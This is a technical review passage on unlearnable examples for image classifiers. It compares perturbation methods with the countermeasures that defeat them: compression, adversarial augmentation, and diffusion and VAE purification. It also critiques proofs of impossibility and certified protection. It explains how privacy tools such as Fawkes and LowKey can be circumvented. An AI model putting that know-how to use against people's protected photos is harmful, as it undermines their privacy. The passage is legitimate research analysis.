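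Both tools also degrade the real content. On clean CIFAR-10 images, greyscale lowers accuracy by about two points compared with ordinary training, and JPEG lowers it by about nine, to 85.38%. Adversarial training at 8/255 lowers accuracy by about as much as JPEG but takes far more computation. When Zhu, Yu and Gao applied the compression method to their own perturbed datasets, accuracy was between 83% and 86% for five of the six main kinds of noise, so the noise caused little of the remaining loss. The exception was the pattern of sixteen coloured blocks, at 67.11%. On a 32×32 image, each of those blocks is 8×8 pixels, the block size JPEG uses, so the pattern falls in the coefficients that JPEG preserves best.

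A protector can compute noise that accounts for the compression. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* tests such adaptive noise and finds it stronger but still unsatisfactory, because the trainer can choose the compression after the protector has released the images.

### Adversarial augmentation

Training programs routinely crop, mirror or recolour images to vary them, a practice called augmentation. UEraser, the method in *Learning the Unlearnable* (2023), combines augmentation with the logic of adversarial training. It makes several randomly altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The alterations include cloud-like changes in brightness, standard operations such as rotation, and swapping the red, green and blue channels. A copy in which the noise still provides a shortcut has a low loss, so UEraser tends to select copies in which the alteration has broken that shortcut.

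These alterations can change a colour value by a hundred levels or more and still leave a frog recognisable. The trainer is no longer limited to a small radius, so a protector cannot get past the defence just by making the perturbation larger than that radius.

Zhu, Yu and Gao propose a related method that combines strong cropping, recolouring and random greyscale with adversarial noise. They compute the noise on a two-layer network, which takes less than a third of the time needed with ResNet-18. They also compare the countermeasures on CIFAR-10.

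| Noise | No countermeasure | Best adversarial training | Compression | UEraser | Augmentation plus simple-network noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen coloured blocks | 19.86% | 85.78% | 67.11% | 82.66% | 93.51% |
| Error-minimising | 10.09% | 84.00% | 85.24% | 86.37% | 88.01% |
| Error-maximising | 7.19% | 84.75% | 84.36% | 47.46% | 61.19% |
| Robust error-minimising | 25.30% | 81.06% | 83.84% | 78.39% | 79.28% |
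| Neural tangent | 11.23% | 84.19% | 85.64% | 82.15% | 89.00% |
| Autoregressive | 17.18% | 85.25% | 85.11% | 87.21% | 80.20% |

For every kind of noise, at least one countermeasure raises accuracy above 83%. Robust error-minimising noise takes nearly a day to compute, yet compression defeats it about as easily as the others. Error-maximising noise resists augmentation best, but adversarial training and compression easily defeat it.

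In October 2026, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replaced random choice with a directed search over as many as 18 operations. They first train a surrogate on the perturbed images until it relies on the shortcut, and then freeze it. Next, they look for a combination of operations $T$ that minimises

$$-L(f(T(x)),y)+0.1\,\|\phi(T(x))-\phi(x)\|_2^2+0.1\,\|T(x)-x\|_2^2.$$

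The first term rewards operations that make the surrogate fail. The other terms limit how much the image changes, both in its pixels and in the features $\phi$ of a separate network, so that the search doesn't just destroy the image.

For error-minimising noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 80.0% with the directed search and 77.29% with random choice from the same operations. UEraser's short fixed list did better than either, at 83.88%. The directed search also adapts closely to the noise it has seen. Operations learned from error-minimising noise gave only 22.10% on autoregressive noise, where UEraser gave 89.36%. On neural tangent noise they gave 54.95%, which rose to 85.88% after a new search on that noise. (The results for targeted adversarial noise match those for error-minimising noise to the last digit in both the directed and the random version, so they may be copying errors.)

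Dang and colleagues tested only a perturbation budget of 8/255 and leave other budgets to future work. They expect their method to still work against a protector who hardens the noise against particular operations, because the search would shift its weight to operations the protector had not anticipated. They base this on an argument about gradients and did not test it. The method's failure on autoregressive noise shows that the search can miss an effective operation even when nobody has tried to hide it.

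## Can diffusion models remove any perturbation that leaves the image intact?

Diffusion models have removed most of the perturbations of this kind that researchers have tried on small images, but nobody has shown that they can remove all of them. In *The Devil's Advocate*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) cleaned protected CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model before training on them, which raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 8–25% to 86–92%. They also conclude from a theorem that a perturbation cannot both protect strongly and leave the image intact, but the theorem does not establish this. A better argument for a similar conclusion starts from the fact that people can still recognise the pictures.

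### How AVATAR cleans an image

A diffusion model generates images. Its developers add random noise to photographs in many small steps until only noise is left, and train a network to undo each step. The network can then turn pure noise into new pictures. AVATAR, a method by Dolatabadi and colleagues, instead adds only some of the noise to a protected photograph and then uses the network to remove it.

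1. Choose a step $t^*$ at which the subject is still visible through the noise. Most of the experiments use step 100.
2. Add all the noise up to that step at once. If $\tilde x$ is the protected image and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, the result is
$$\bar x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,\tilde x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}\,\epsilon.$$
3. Run the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0, one step at a time:
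$$\bar x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\big(\bar x_t+\beta_t\,s(\bar x_t,t)\big)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon_t.$$
4. Do this once for every image, keep the labels, and train an ordinary classifier on the results.

Here $\beta_t$ sets how much noise is added at step $t$, and $\alpha_{t^*}$ is the product of $1-\beta_t$ over all steps up to $t^*$. The network $s$ estimates which change would make the noisy image more probable.

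With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.9 at step 100, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels out of 255. This is much larger than a perturbation of 8/255 at any single colour value, but it does not remove the shortcut. Measured along one fixed pattern, as in the earlier examples, a full perturbation of 8/255 adds up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, while the random noise typically adds up to only about 0.17, so a classifier could still find the pattern. The denoising must therefore remove most of the perturbation, which it does by filling in detail typical of photographs in place of the protector's pattern.

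Cleaning also damages the image. When Dolatabadi and colleagues ran unprotected CIFAR-10 images through the process at step 100, the average PSNR was 22.5 dB, which means a typical change of 19 levels per colour value. The squared error is more than five times the maximum a protector can introduce under a budget of 8/255. The trainer can accept this damage because, unlike the protected images, the cleaned ones don't have to look acceptable to viewers.

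### What cleaning recovers

The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after training on uncleaned and cleaned images. The ImageNet subset has 100 classes.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, uncleaned | CIFAR-10, cleaned | ImageNet subset, uncleaned | ImageNet subset, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.50% | 90.16% | 80.05% | – |
| Error-minimising | 24.85% | 90.95% | 1.78% | 72.84% |
| Targeted adversarial | 7.86% | 90.71% | 9.14% | 76.52% |
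| Robust error-minimising | 20.50% | 88.49% | 13.28% | 39.79% |
| Neural tangent | 11.49% | 87.95% | 74.74% | 71.08% |
| Synthetic coloured blocks | 10.82% | 85.69% | 43.48% | 59.85% |
| Autoregressive | 12.09% | 91.57% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, three kinds of noise have no measurable effect after cleaning. Classifiers trained on the cleaned images are at least as accurate as those trained on unprotected images put through the same process, so the remaining loss of accuracy comes from the cleaning. Even robust error-minimising noise lowers accuracy by less than two further percentage points. On CIFAR-100, cleaning restores accuracy to between 58.5% and 65.7%, compared with 75.01% for training on the original unprotected images.

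Diffusion cleaning works less well on ImageNet. With robust noise, the classifier reaches only half of its normal accuracy after cleaning. Neural tangent noise hardly harmed the classifier even before cleaning, despite a perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), and cleaning slightly lowered accuracy. The difference between datasets may arise because a faint remainder of the pattern adds up across 49 times as many colour values in a 224×224 image as in a 32×32 one.

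A trainer can clean protected images with a downloaded general-purpose diffusion model and doesn't need clean images of the same kind. This matters because a trainer who had such images would not need the protected copies. The diffusion model for CIFAR-10 had learned from clean CIFAR-10 images, so Dolatabadi and colleagues trained one on part of the data and protected another part. Removing the overlap made no difference. They also cleaned CIFAR-10 with a model trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32×32, and accuracy was between 83.0% and 90.6%, at most three points lower than with the model trained on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the ImageNet model mostly did better than one trained on house numbers.

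### Faces at 16/255 and budgets up to 32/255

Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' face-identification experiment with noise at 16/255, twice the usual budget. They protected 50 of the 10,572 people in WebFace with four kinds of noise, then cleaned the photographs with a diffusion model trained on a different collection of faces. A network trained on the cleaned photographs recognised the protected people when the noise was error-minimising, robust error-minimising or targeted adversarial. The fourth kind, coloured blocks, still protected them but left a plainly visible pattern on the faces.

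Dolatabadi and colleagues treat this as an example of their theorem, since the one perturbation that survived had spoiled the picture. But all four perturbations had the same L∞ budget, so a larger maximum change cannot explain the difference. In their caption, they suggest another cause, the more global structure of the blocks. A denoiser can distinguish fine grain from lighting or skin tone more easily than it can a broad patch of colour. The diffusion model was also poorly suited to the photographs, which had to be enlarged from 112×112 to the 256×256 it works on, then shrunk again.

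To test the effect of size directly, they protected four randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes at four budgets between 4/255 and 32/255. Cleaning became less effective as the perturbation grew. They used the cleaning settings from an earlier experiment at every budget, so the decline shows what a fixed amount of cleaning can remove. A trainer who saw large perturbations could start from a later step, although this would also destroy more of the image's content.

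### D-VAE, a purifier that needs no clean images

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, clean the images with a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained only on the protected dataset. The VAE compresses each image into a set of numbers called latents and rebuilds the image from them. A penalty in its training loss limits how much information the latents can carry. When the limit is tight, the VAE tends to leave out the perturbation.

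To explain this, the researchers consider a feature whose average differs between two classes by $2\delta$ and which varies within each class with standard deviation $\sigma$. A good shortcut has a large ratio $r=\delta/\sigma$, because it separates the classes widely and hardly varies within them. The VAE's penalty pushes its latents towards a standard normal distribution. After rescaling, the feature's divergence from that distribution satisfies

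$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln(1+r^2),$$

and it grows with $r$. The best shortcuts are therefore the most expensive features to keep. This analysis assumes two classes and independent Gaussian features, and it would apply equally to real content that separated the classes as sharply, so it is only a rough guide to photographs. It does suggest that a stronger perturbation need not be harder to remove, since making the pattern larger also raises $r$.

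The full method, D-VAE, has two stages:

1. Train the VAE under a tight limit, so that the rebuilt images are poor copies and most of the perturbation stays in the difference between image and copy. At the same time, train a second decoder to predict this difference from the latents and a learned code for the image's class. Subtract the prediction from the image.
2. Train a new D-VAE on the results under a looser limit and subtract its prediction as well. Then pass the images through once more and keep the rebuilt versions.

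The class code helps because perturbations within a class are usually much more alike than the photographs are. When the researchers added the extracted error-minimising perturbations to clean CIFAR-10 images, a classifier trained on the resulting images reached only 9.6% accuracy, so the second decoder had captured the part of the perturbation that lowers accuracy.

The next table compares the two purifiers on CIFAR-10, using the D-VAE paper's own runs of AVATAR.

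| Noise | Limit | AVATAR | D-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | L∞ 8/255 | 89.54% | 91.42% |
| Targeted adversarial | L∞ 8/255 | 89.13% | 90.48% |
| Robust error-minimising | L∞ 8/255 | 86.06% | 86.38% |
| Neural tangent | L∞ 8/255 | 80.72% | 89.21% |
| Autoregressive | L2 length 1 | 89.64% | 91.77% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 1 pixel | 71.62% | 88.95% |
| Coloured blocks | L2 length 1 | 81.15% | 91.20% |
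| Coloured blocks | L2 length 4 | 41.70% | 86.43% |

The last row matters most for the claimed conflict between protection and image quality. An L2 length of 4 gives a CIFAR-10 image a PSNR of about 22.8 dB, so these blocks are easy to see. They defeat AVATAR but not D-VAE, so a protector can visibly degrade an image and still fail to protect it.

D-VAE's two operations remove different patterns. Subtraction in the first stage was enough to restore 93.47% accuracy for the fainter blocks, but only 21.12% for targeted adversarial noise, which the later compression removes. On the ImageNet subset, D-VAE reached 72.56% with robust noise, where AVATAR had reached 39.79% in Dolatabadi and colleagues' test. (For two kinds of noise, the D-VAE paper's ImageNet figures for rival countermeasures repeat its CIFAR-100 figures to the last digit, so they may be copying errors.)

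### The theorem behind the impossibility claim

Let $x$ be the original image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $d$ the number of colour values. Let $\Delta$ be the expected squared error that AVATAR introduces when it cleans the unprotected original. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a guarantee in terms of $s=t^*\beta_{t^*}$, which stands for the amount of noise. If

$$s\ \ge\ 2\ln\frac{4d+2\|\delta\|^2}{\mu\Delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s\ \le\ \frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}$$

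for some constant $\mu>0$, then the cleaned image $\bar x_0$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar x_0-x\|^2\ \le\ 2(\mu+1)\Delta.$$

A larger perturbation raises the lower limit on $s$, so the trainer has to add more noise, and too much noise destroys the content. From this they infer that a protector needs larger perturbations to resist cleaning, but that these ruin the image, so "achieving both goals of availability attacks" at once is impossible.

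The theorem is not very informative, because the amount of noise it requires barely depends on the perturbation. The paper does not put numbers into the theorem, but a CIFAR-10 image with $d=3{,}072$ and values between −1 and 1 can serve as an example. A budget of 8/255 limits $\|\delta\|^2$ to 12.1, so the perturbation contributes at most $2\|\delta\|^2\approx 24$ to the lower limit on $s$, compared with $4d=12{,}288$. Raising the budget to 32/255 increases the lower limit by less than 0.06.

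The proof has a deeper problem. It bounds the squared distance between the cleaned protected image and the cleaned original by

$$(\|\delta\|^2+2d)\,e^{-s/2}+2ds.$$

At $s=0$ the slope of this expression is $d-\|\delta\|^2/2$, which is positive unless the perturbation typically moves a value by about 70% of the full colour range or more ($\|\delta\|^2 \ge 2d$). When the slope is positive, the bound is smallest at $s=0$, where AVATAR adds no noise and leaves the perturbation in place, so the bound cannot explain why adding noise helps.

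The two conditions also conflict unless the guaranteed error is enormous. With $\delta$ left out, they require

$$2\ln\!\left(\frac{4d}{\mu\Delta}\right)\le\frac{\mu\Delta}{4d},$$

which holds only if $\mu\Delta$ is at least about $2.8d$. The guaranteed error $2(\mu+1)\Delta$ is then more than $5.6d$. But two images with values between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2 per value, or $4d$ in total squared error. Any image at all, including a black rectangle, would satisfy the guarantee. AVATAR's measured error at 22.5 dB is about $0.022d$, some 250 times smaller than the theorem promises.

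The proof further assumes that each denoising step brings any two images closer together by a factor of at most

$$\lambda_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,\frac{1-\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\alpha_t}.$$

At the last step, $\alpha_0=1$ and the factor is zero, so every photograph would turn into the same picture apart from a little noise, which does not happen with any useful diffusion model.

A better proof could probably remove the large terms in $d$, for instance by adding the same random noise to the protected image and the original. But it would still bound only the distance between two images, which is a poor predictor of what a classifier learns. FUSE reduced accuracy to 11% with changes of at most 2/255, while AVATAR's output is typically 19/255 away from the original and trains a good classifier. A proof that invisible protection is impossible would have to show that every perturbation below some size leaves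 the cleaned images learnable. The evidence against invisible protection is therefore experimental, and the experiments cover particular kinds of noise, none of which was designed to survive a diffusion model.

### If people can recognise the image, can a trainer use it?

There is a more general argument that does not depend on norms or on any one purifier. It has four premises:

1. Protected photographs are of use to viewers only if people can still recognise what they show.
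2. If people can recognise the subject, the image still contains the information that identifies it.
3. Some learner can therefore use the image despite the perturbation, and a trainer can eventually build one.
4. The protector cannot change an image after release, while the trainer can keep trying new methods on it.

If all four hold, any protection that leaves an image recognisable will fail sooner or later.

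The first premise is true almost by definition, at least for photographs that people post to show something. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) likewise assume that other people must still be able to identify the user in a portrait. This assumption excludes techniques that blur or replace the face.

The second premise is also hard to deny, but the third requires more than recognition. Someone who sees a frog in a perturbed picture has already learned about frogs from other pictures, but the trainer needs a learner that can pick up something new from perturbed images alone. People seem able to do this too. Anyone shown ten faintly perturbed portraits of a stranger could probably recognise that stranger in the street, because they have seen thousands of other faces and know which kinds of variation to ignore.

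A trainer can supply the same kind of background knowledge with a pretrained network or a diffusion model. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to trainers who have such models than to those who start with an untrained ResNet-18, as in most experiments. CLIP, for example, still classified CIFAR-10 well after training on FUSE images that left a new network at chance level. But a suitable learner could exist without anyone knowing how to build it or what resources it would need. Human vision shows that the task is possible, but the evidence that current methods can do it comes only from experiments such as those with AVATAR and D-VAE.

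### Images cannot be updated

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defend the fourth premise in detail. In their model, users release perturbed pictures in rounds and the trainer keeps everything. If the trainer finds a method that defeats all perturbations up to some date, it can ignore any pictures released later. Improving the perturbation does not help anyone whose pictures the trainer already has, so there is no arms race in the usual sense. The old pictures stay useful for a long time because face recognition still works on pictures that are ten years old.

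One experiment tested Fawkes and LowKey, two free tools that perturb portraits to prevent face recognition, on photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, a tool perturbed every picture of one person that the trainer would collect, and the results were averaged over 20 people. An ordinary recognition system misidentified the protected people in 55% to 77% of new photographs, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

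A trainer who adapted to the tools removed this advantage by running each tool on other people's pictures and teaching the network to produce similar features for the original and perturbed versions. Protected people were then no harder to recognise than anyone else. Secret randomness for each user might prevent this, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call such a design an open problem and say it would not stop a trainer who waits.

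Waiting for newer recognition systems also defeated the perturbations. Version 1.0 of Fawkes worked against several established systems but failed against MagFace, which appeared in March 2021, before that version's release. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against a network that the researchers had built from CLIP. Upgrading Fawkes did not protect its earlier users either. One recognition system made errors on every test picture when version 1.0 had perturbed all of a person's photographs, but on only 6% when the older version had perturbed half of them.

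These error rates measure how well the tools fool a network that has already been trained, as a test-time attack does. The recognition system uses that network to compare each new photograph with stored ones, so no shortcut forms during training, as it would with unlearnable examples. In both cases, though, the protection was released first and defeated later. Huang and colleagues published error-minimising noise in 2021, and two years later AVATAR restored accuracy on it to 90.95%. Anyone who had shared photographs protected with that noise in the meantime could not withdraw them.

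The argument also applies to visible perturbations, as long as people can still recognise the subject. D-VAE, for example, succeeded against the large coloured blocks. If the argument is right, making the picture somewhat uglier would not give lasting protection. The protector would have to choose between a recognisable image and a protected one, which is worse for them than a trade-off governed by ε.

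### Raising the trainer's costs

A defender of unlearnable examples can reply that protection does not have to be permanent. A perturbation is useful if it makes stealing the images more trouble than they are worth. A company that collects billions of pictures may not want to clean all of them to recover a few protected ones. If it detects the protected images and drops them, they are kept out of training, as their owners wanted.

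Compared with training on clean data, cleaning lowers accuracy by a few points on CIFAR-10, and AVATAR lowers it by at least nine points on CIFAR-100. Yu, Wang and colleagues object that diffusion-based purifiers need a large amount of extra clean data, which they consider impractical. Downloading a trained model largely avoids this need, as the tests with the ImageNet model show, and D-VAE avoids it entirely. The trainer cleans a dataset only once and can then train any number of networks on it, while adversarial training must be repeated for each network.

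Radiya-Dixit and colleagues show that a face-recognition company could avoid losing accuracy on ordinary users by running its most accurate network first and using a more robust one only when the first finds no confident match. They set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of unprotected pictures went through both networks. The combined system was at least as accurate on clean pictures as MagFace alone and kept most of the robust network's resistance to the perturbations. A detector trained on a tool's output found perturbed pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company would not have to clean every picture.

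The reply therefore works best against a trainer who wants many images and does not care whose they are. It is weak against police or a stalker looking for one person, who have reason to put more effort into each picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that people who trust the protection may post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. Those people could be worse off with protection that lasts two years than with none.

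### Certificates based on a network's weights

Two groups have tried to replace this contest with guarantees. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies an upper limit on the clean test accuracy of networks whose weights are close to those of a surrogate model trained on the protected images.

The procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to all the surrogate's weights, measures the clean accuracy $A$ of the resulting network, and repeats this 1,000 times. Let $h_q(\theta)$ be the accuracy that a share $q$ of such random networks do not exceed when the noise is centred on weights $\theta$. The theorem states that for surrogate weights $\hat\theta$ and any shift $\upsilon$ of L2 length up to $\eta$,

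$$h_q(\hat\theta+\upsilon)\ \le\ h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta),\qquad \bar q=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, $\bar q$ is about 0.994. The certificate is then roughly the accuracy of the sixth-best network in 1,000, plus a margin for sampling error. For perturbations that the researchers designed to lower this score, it was 13.72% on CIFAR-10 and 1.52% on CIFAR-100.

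The guarantee holds with probability 0.9 for a network drawn at random in this way. It does not cover every network within the radius, and a trainer does not draw weights at random. Wang and colleagues ran what they call a recovery attack on a classifier trained normally on their protected CIFAR-10 images. They fine-tuned it on 20% of the clean training set, keeping its weights within an L2 distance of 2 of their starting values. Accuracy rose from 11.62% to 72.37%, and most of the gain came within a distance of 1. The attack is not a practical threat, because those 10,000 clean images alone would train a better classifier, but it shows that accurate networks can lie very close to a poisoned one.

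Wang and colleagues argue that the certificate covers ordinary retraining because the weights from ten separate runs differed by a standard deviation of only 0.01. But ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so two such runs are about 33 apart in L2 distance, far outside the certified radius of 1. The added noise, with a standard deviation of 0.8 per weight, moves a network much further, by about 2,650. It does so in random directions, though, and almost none of the resulting networks will be as close to the surrogate as a retrained one is. Also, a low score is informative only if a network trained on clean images would keep its accuracy under the same noise.

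The certificate guarantees even less if the trainer cleans the images first. AVATAR and D-VAE change the training data, so the weights learned from cleaned images need not be close to those of a surrogate trained on uncleaned ones.

### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, aim for a guarantee that holds for every learning algorithm. The Bayes error of a classification problem is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

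$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c p(c\mid x)\Big].$$

If two classes overlap, so that the same image could belong to either, no method can avoid some errors. The researchers try to make the protected images overlap in this way. They estimate the probability of class $c$ at image $x_i$ from the labels of similar images,

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=c}k(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}k(x_j,x_i)},$$

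where $k$ is a measure of similarity that falls off with distance. For photographs, they measure the distance between features from a ResNet-18. They then adjust all the images by gradient steps to raise the estimated error, clipping each change to 8/255. On CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

With small enough steps, the procedure provably never lowers this estimate, even if some images have to stay unchanged. The proof doesn't establish how much the estimate rises. The estimate also depends on one network's features, whereas the true Bayes error is a minimum over all classifiers, including people. If viewers can still tell the protected frogs from the protected trucks, the true Bayes error can't be higher than the viewers' error rate. A perturbation that leaves the images recognisable therefore can't raise the true Bayes error very much.

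The Bayes error of the training images also does not determine accuracy on clean ones. Error-minimising noise makes the training images easier to classify, which should if anything lower their Bayes error, yet a classifier trained on them does poorly on clean images. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' own comparison, the noise reduced accuracy on a fully protected CIFAR-10 to 20.50%, while their method reduced it to 28.12%.

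Their results on mixed data are more impressive than the guarantee. When half of the CIFAR-10 training images were clean and half carried their noise, ResNet-18 reached 69.68% accuracy. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%, and adding images with error-minimising noise instead gave 92.51%. Adding their protected images to the clean half therefore lowered accuracy by more than 21 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255, whereas Yu and Sakuma's method did little harm to models trained on mixed data until its budget was larger.

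The harm lasts only as long as the trainer keeps using the protected half of the data. Dropping that half would restore accuracy to 91.16%, and testing each data source separately, as Yu and Sakuma tried, might be enough to identify it. Adversarial training on the fully protected dataset raised accuracy from 28.12% to 74.5%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compare this with ordinary training on clean images and call the resulting model largely unusable. But adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean CIFAR-10, to about 85% in other groups' tests with perturbations of up to 8/255, so their noise probably accounts for only about half of the remaining drop in accuracy.

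## Can protection be made stronger without making it more visible?

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, recent designs have mainly improved protection against trainers who start from a pretrained network or learn without labels. The largest gains on CIFAR-10 against adversarial training and compression came from perturbations that exceed 8/255, sometimes in papers that state 8/255 as their limit. FUSE had already shown that a perturbation can be designed to withstand a low-pass filter without being made larger, but stronger countermeasures are harder to overcome this way.

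### Hiding a second picture

Meng and colleagues suspected that countermeasures remove most perturbations easily because the perturbations contain no recognisable shapes. Their method, deep hiding, therefore hides a whole picture in each photograph, for example a desk in a photograph of a snake.

1. Generate the pictures to hide. For each class, choose a caption unlike those of the other classes, trace the outlines of a matching photograph, and let the image generator Stable Diffusion draw new pictures from both.
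2. Split the photograph and the hidden picture into low and high frequencies with a wavelet transform, which also records where in the image each detail lies.
3. Pass the two sets of numbers, $z_c$ for the photograph and $z_h$ for the hidden picture, through a chain of blocks. Block $i$ computes
$$z_c^{i}=z_c^{i-1}+\phi(z_h^{i-1}),\qquad z_h^{i}=z_h^{i-1}\odot\exp\!\big(\alpha\,\rho(z_c^{i})\big)+\eta(z_c^{i}),$$
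where $\phi$, $\rho$ and $\eta$ are small networks and $\alpha$ is a constant.
4. Turn the final $z_c$ back into an image and clip every change to 8/255.

Meng and colleagues train the blocks to recover the hidden picture when run in reverse. The training loss also penalises a mean squared error above (8/255)² and any change to the low frequencies, where viewers would notice it most. A final term keeps the perturbations within a class similar to one another.

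As with other shortcuts, the hidden shapes protect images only if they predict the label. When the researchers hid an arbitrary picture in each photograph, ResNet-18 still reached 94.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they used one arbitrary picture per class, accuracy fell to 9.99%.

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all images in a class hide the same picture. In the last column, the researchers left out the clipping in step 4.

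| Training procedure | Clean images | Deep hiding, clipped | Deep hiding, not clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.59% | 10.08% | 10.00% |
| Greyscale | 92.80% | 10.32% | 10.00% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 88.71% | 30.23% | 10.00% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 90.89% | 78.96% | 23.62% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 85.22% | 83.98% | 72.97% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 84.19% | 82.21% | 10.00% |
| AVATAR | 90.35% | 87.38% | – |

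Meng and colleagues emphasise that, with the clipped version, accuracy averaged 33.01% over 14 training procedures, the lowest in their comparison. But a trainer needs only one effective countermeasure. Strong JPEG compression and adversarial training each bring accuracy to within two percentage points of what the same procedure achieves on clean images, and AVATAR comes within three.

Deep hiding within 8/255 does better on the 100-class ImageNet subset. JPEG compression at quality 10 left accuracy at 25.12%, compared with 50% to 54% for four older kinds of noise. The strongest countermeasure tested on this subset was adversarial training, which reached 42.14% accuracy on protected images and 48.24% on clean ones. The hiding network was trained on this subset, and the larger images give it more room to hide a picture. Meng and colleagues report AVATAR results only for CIFAR-10.

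Without the clipping, accuracy under adversarial training on CIFAR-10 dropped from 82.21% to 10.00%, while PSNR fell only from 33.55 to 31.76 dB. The typical change per colour value rose from 5.4 to 6.6 levels out of 255. By PSNR, the unclipped images are still closer to the originals than images with noise from *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, which stays within the 8/255 limit and gives a PSNR of 30.2 dB.

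The gain therefore comes from distortion that an L∞ limit would forbid but hardly affects the average error. Some values change by more than 8/255, presumably along edges and in busy texture, and adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 can't cancel those changes. This looks like a good trade-off for someone who cares more about how the protected images look than about the norm of the perturbation, but PSNR is the only measure of image quality that supports it. Meng and colleagues report neither the largest change nor a test with a larger training radius.

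### A colour shift outside the budget

In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present DUNE, a method that adds two perturbations to every image. The first is ordinary noise within 8/255, made much as in targeted adversarial poisoning. Thirty signed-gradient steps push each image towards the class three places further along in the label order, as classified by five checkpoints from one ResNet-18's training. The second is a colour shift, which adds one number to all the red values in an image, another to the green and a third to the blue. All images in a class get the same three numbers.

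To find the shifts, the method moves ten candidates per class through the possible values for ten rounds, pulling each towards the best candidates so far. Candidates score well if they make the surrogates misclassify the image, and are penalised for a PSNR below 20 dB, an SSIM below 0.80 or an LPIPS above 0.03.

The 8/255 limit does not apply to the colour shift. A PSNR of 20 dB corresponds to a typical change of 25.5/255, more than three times that limit, and a shift confined to one colour channel could reach 44/255. The other two thresholds probably restrict the search less than the PSNR threshold does, because falling 1 dB short on PSNR adds 1 to the loss, while exceeding the LPIPS threshold by 0.05 adds only 0.05. Wang and colleagues don't report the quality of the finished images.

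Their own ablation shows how much the colour shift contributes. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Perturbation | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise within 8/255 | 12.77% | 77.50% | 9.82% | 80.65% |
| Colour shift | 20.70% | 28.96% | 64.44% | 31.93% |
| Both | 12.54% | 24.41% | 11.85% | 31.18% |

Nearly all the resistance to adversarial training and JPEG compression comes from the colour shift, as the earlier results would predict, since the shift can be much larger than the training radius and JPEG preserves a block's average colour best. The noise is still useful because it survives greyscale conversion, which removes much of the colour shift. Combining the two is good design, but the noise, which is the part that stays within the perturbation budget, is no more robust than older noise.

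A comparison on CIFAR-10 tested 13 protection methods against seven countermeasures. The best countermeasure against DUNE was ECLIPSE, a purifier based on a diffusion model, which reached 57.49% accuracy. For each of the other 12 methods, the best countermeasure reached between 72% and 90%. CUDA gave the second-strongest protection, and its perturbations also exceed 8/255. On the ImageNet subset, DUNE had almost no advantage against UEraser, which reached 49.22% accuracy on DUNE images and between 49.80% and 53.40% on images with four other kinds of noise.

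Wang and colleagues also tested trainers who know how DUNE works. Adding random colour shifts and random noise to the training images left four networks below 30% accuracy. Normalising the colour channels of each image separately and then applying JPEG compression worked better, raising ResNet-18's accuracy to 67.97%. Subtracting a channel's average removes any uniform shift exactly, except where the shift pushed values past black or white. They don't report adversarial training on the normalised images, which would be the obvious next step because adversarial training reaches 77.50% when only the noise is present.

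Viewers may mind the colour shift less than you'd expect from its PSNR. In the viewer study described earlier, most people didn't notice a strong colour filter unless they saw the original next to it. That would make DUNE more acceptable, but its protection still comes from a larger change to the image.

### Trainers who start from a pretrained network

Many developers download a pretrained network and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own images. The earlier test with CLIP was one such case, and *When Priors Backfire* examines how well a range of unlearnable examples work against fine-tuning.

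The researchers took networks trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer and fine-tuned all the parameters on protected images. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and each result is an average over five runs. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10. TUE is a method from 2023, GUE is one from 2024, and BAIT is the paper's own remedy.

| Noise | Random starting parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet |
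|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Synthetic coloured blocks | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% |
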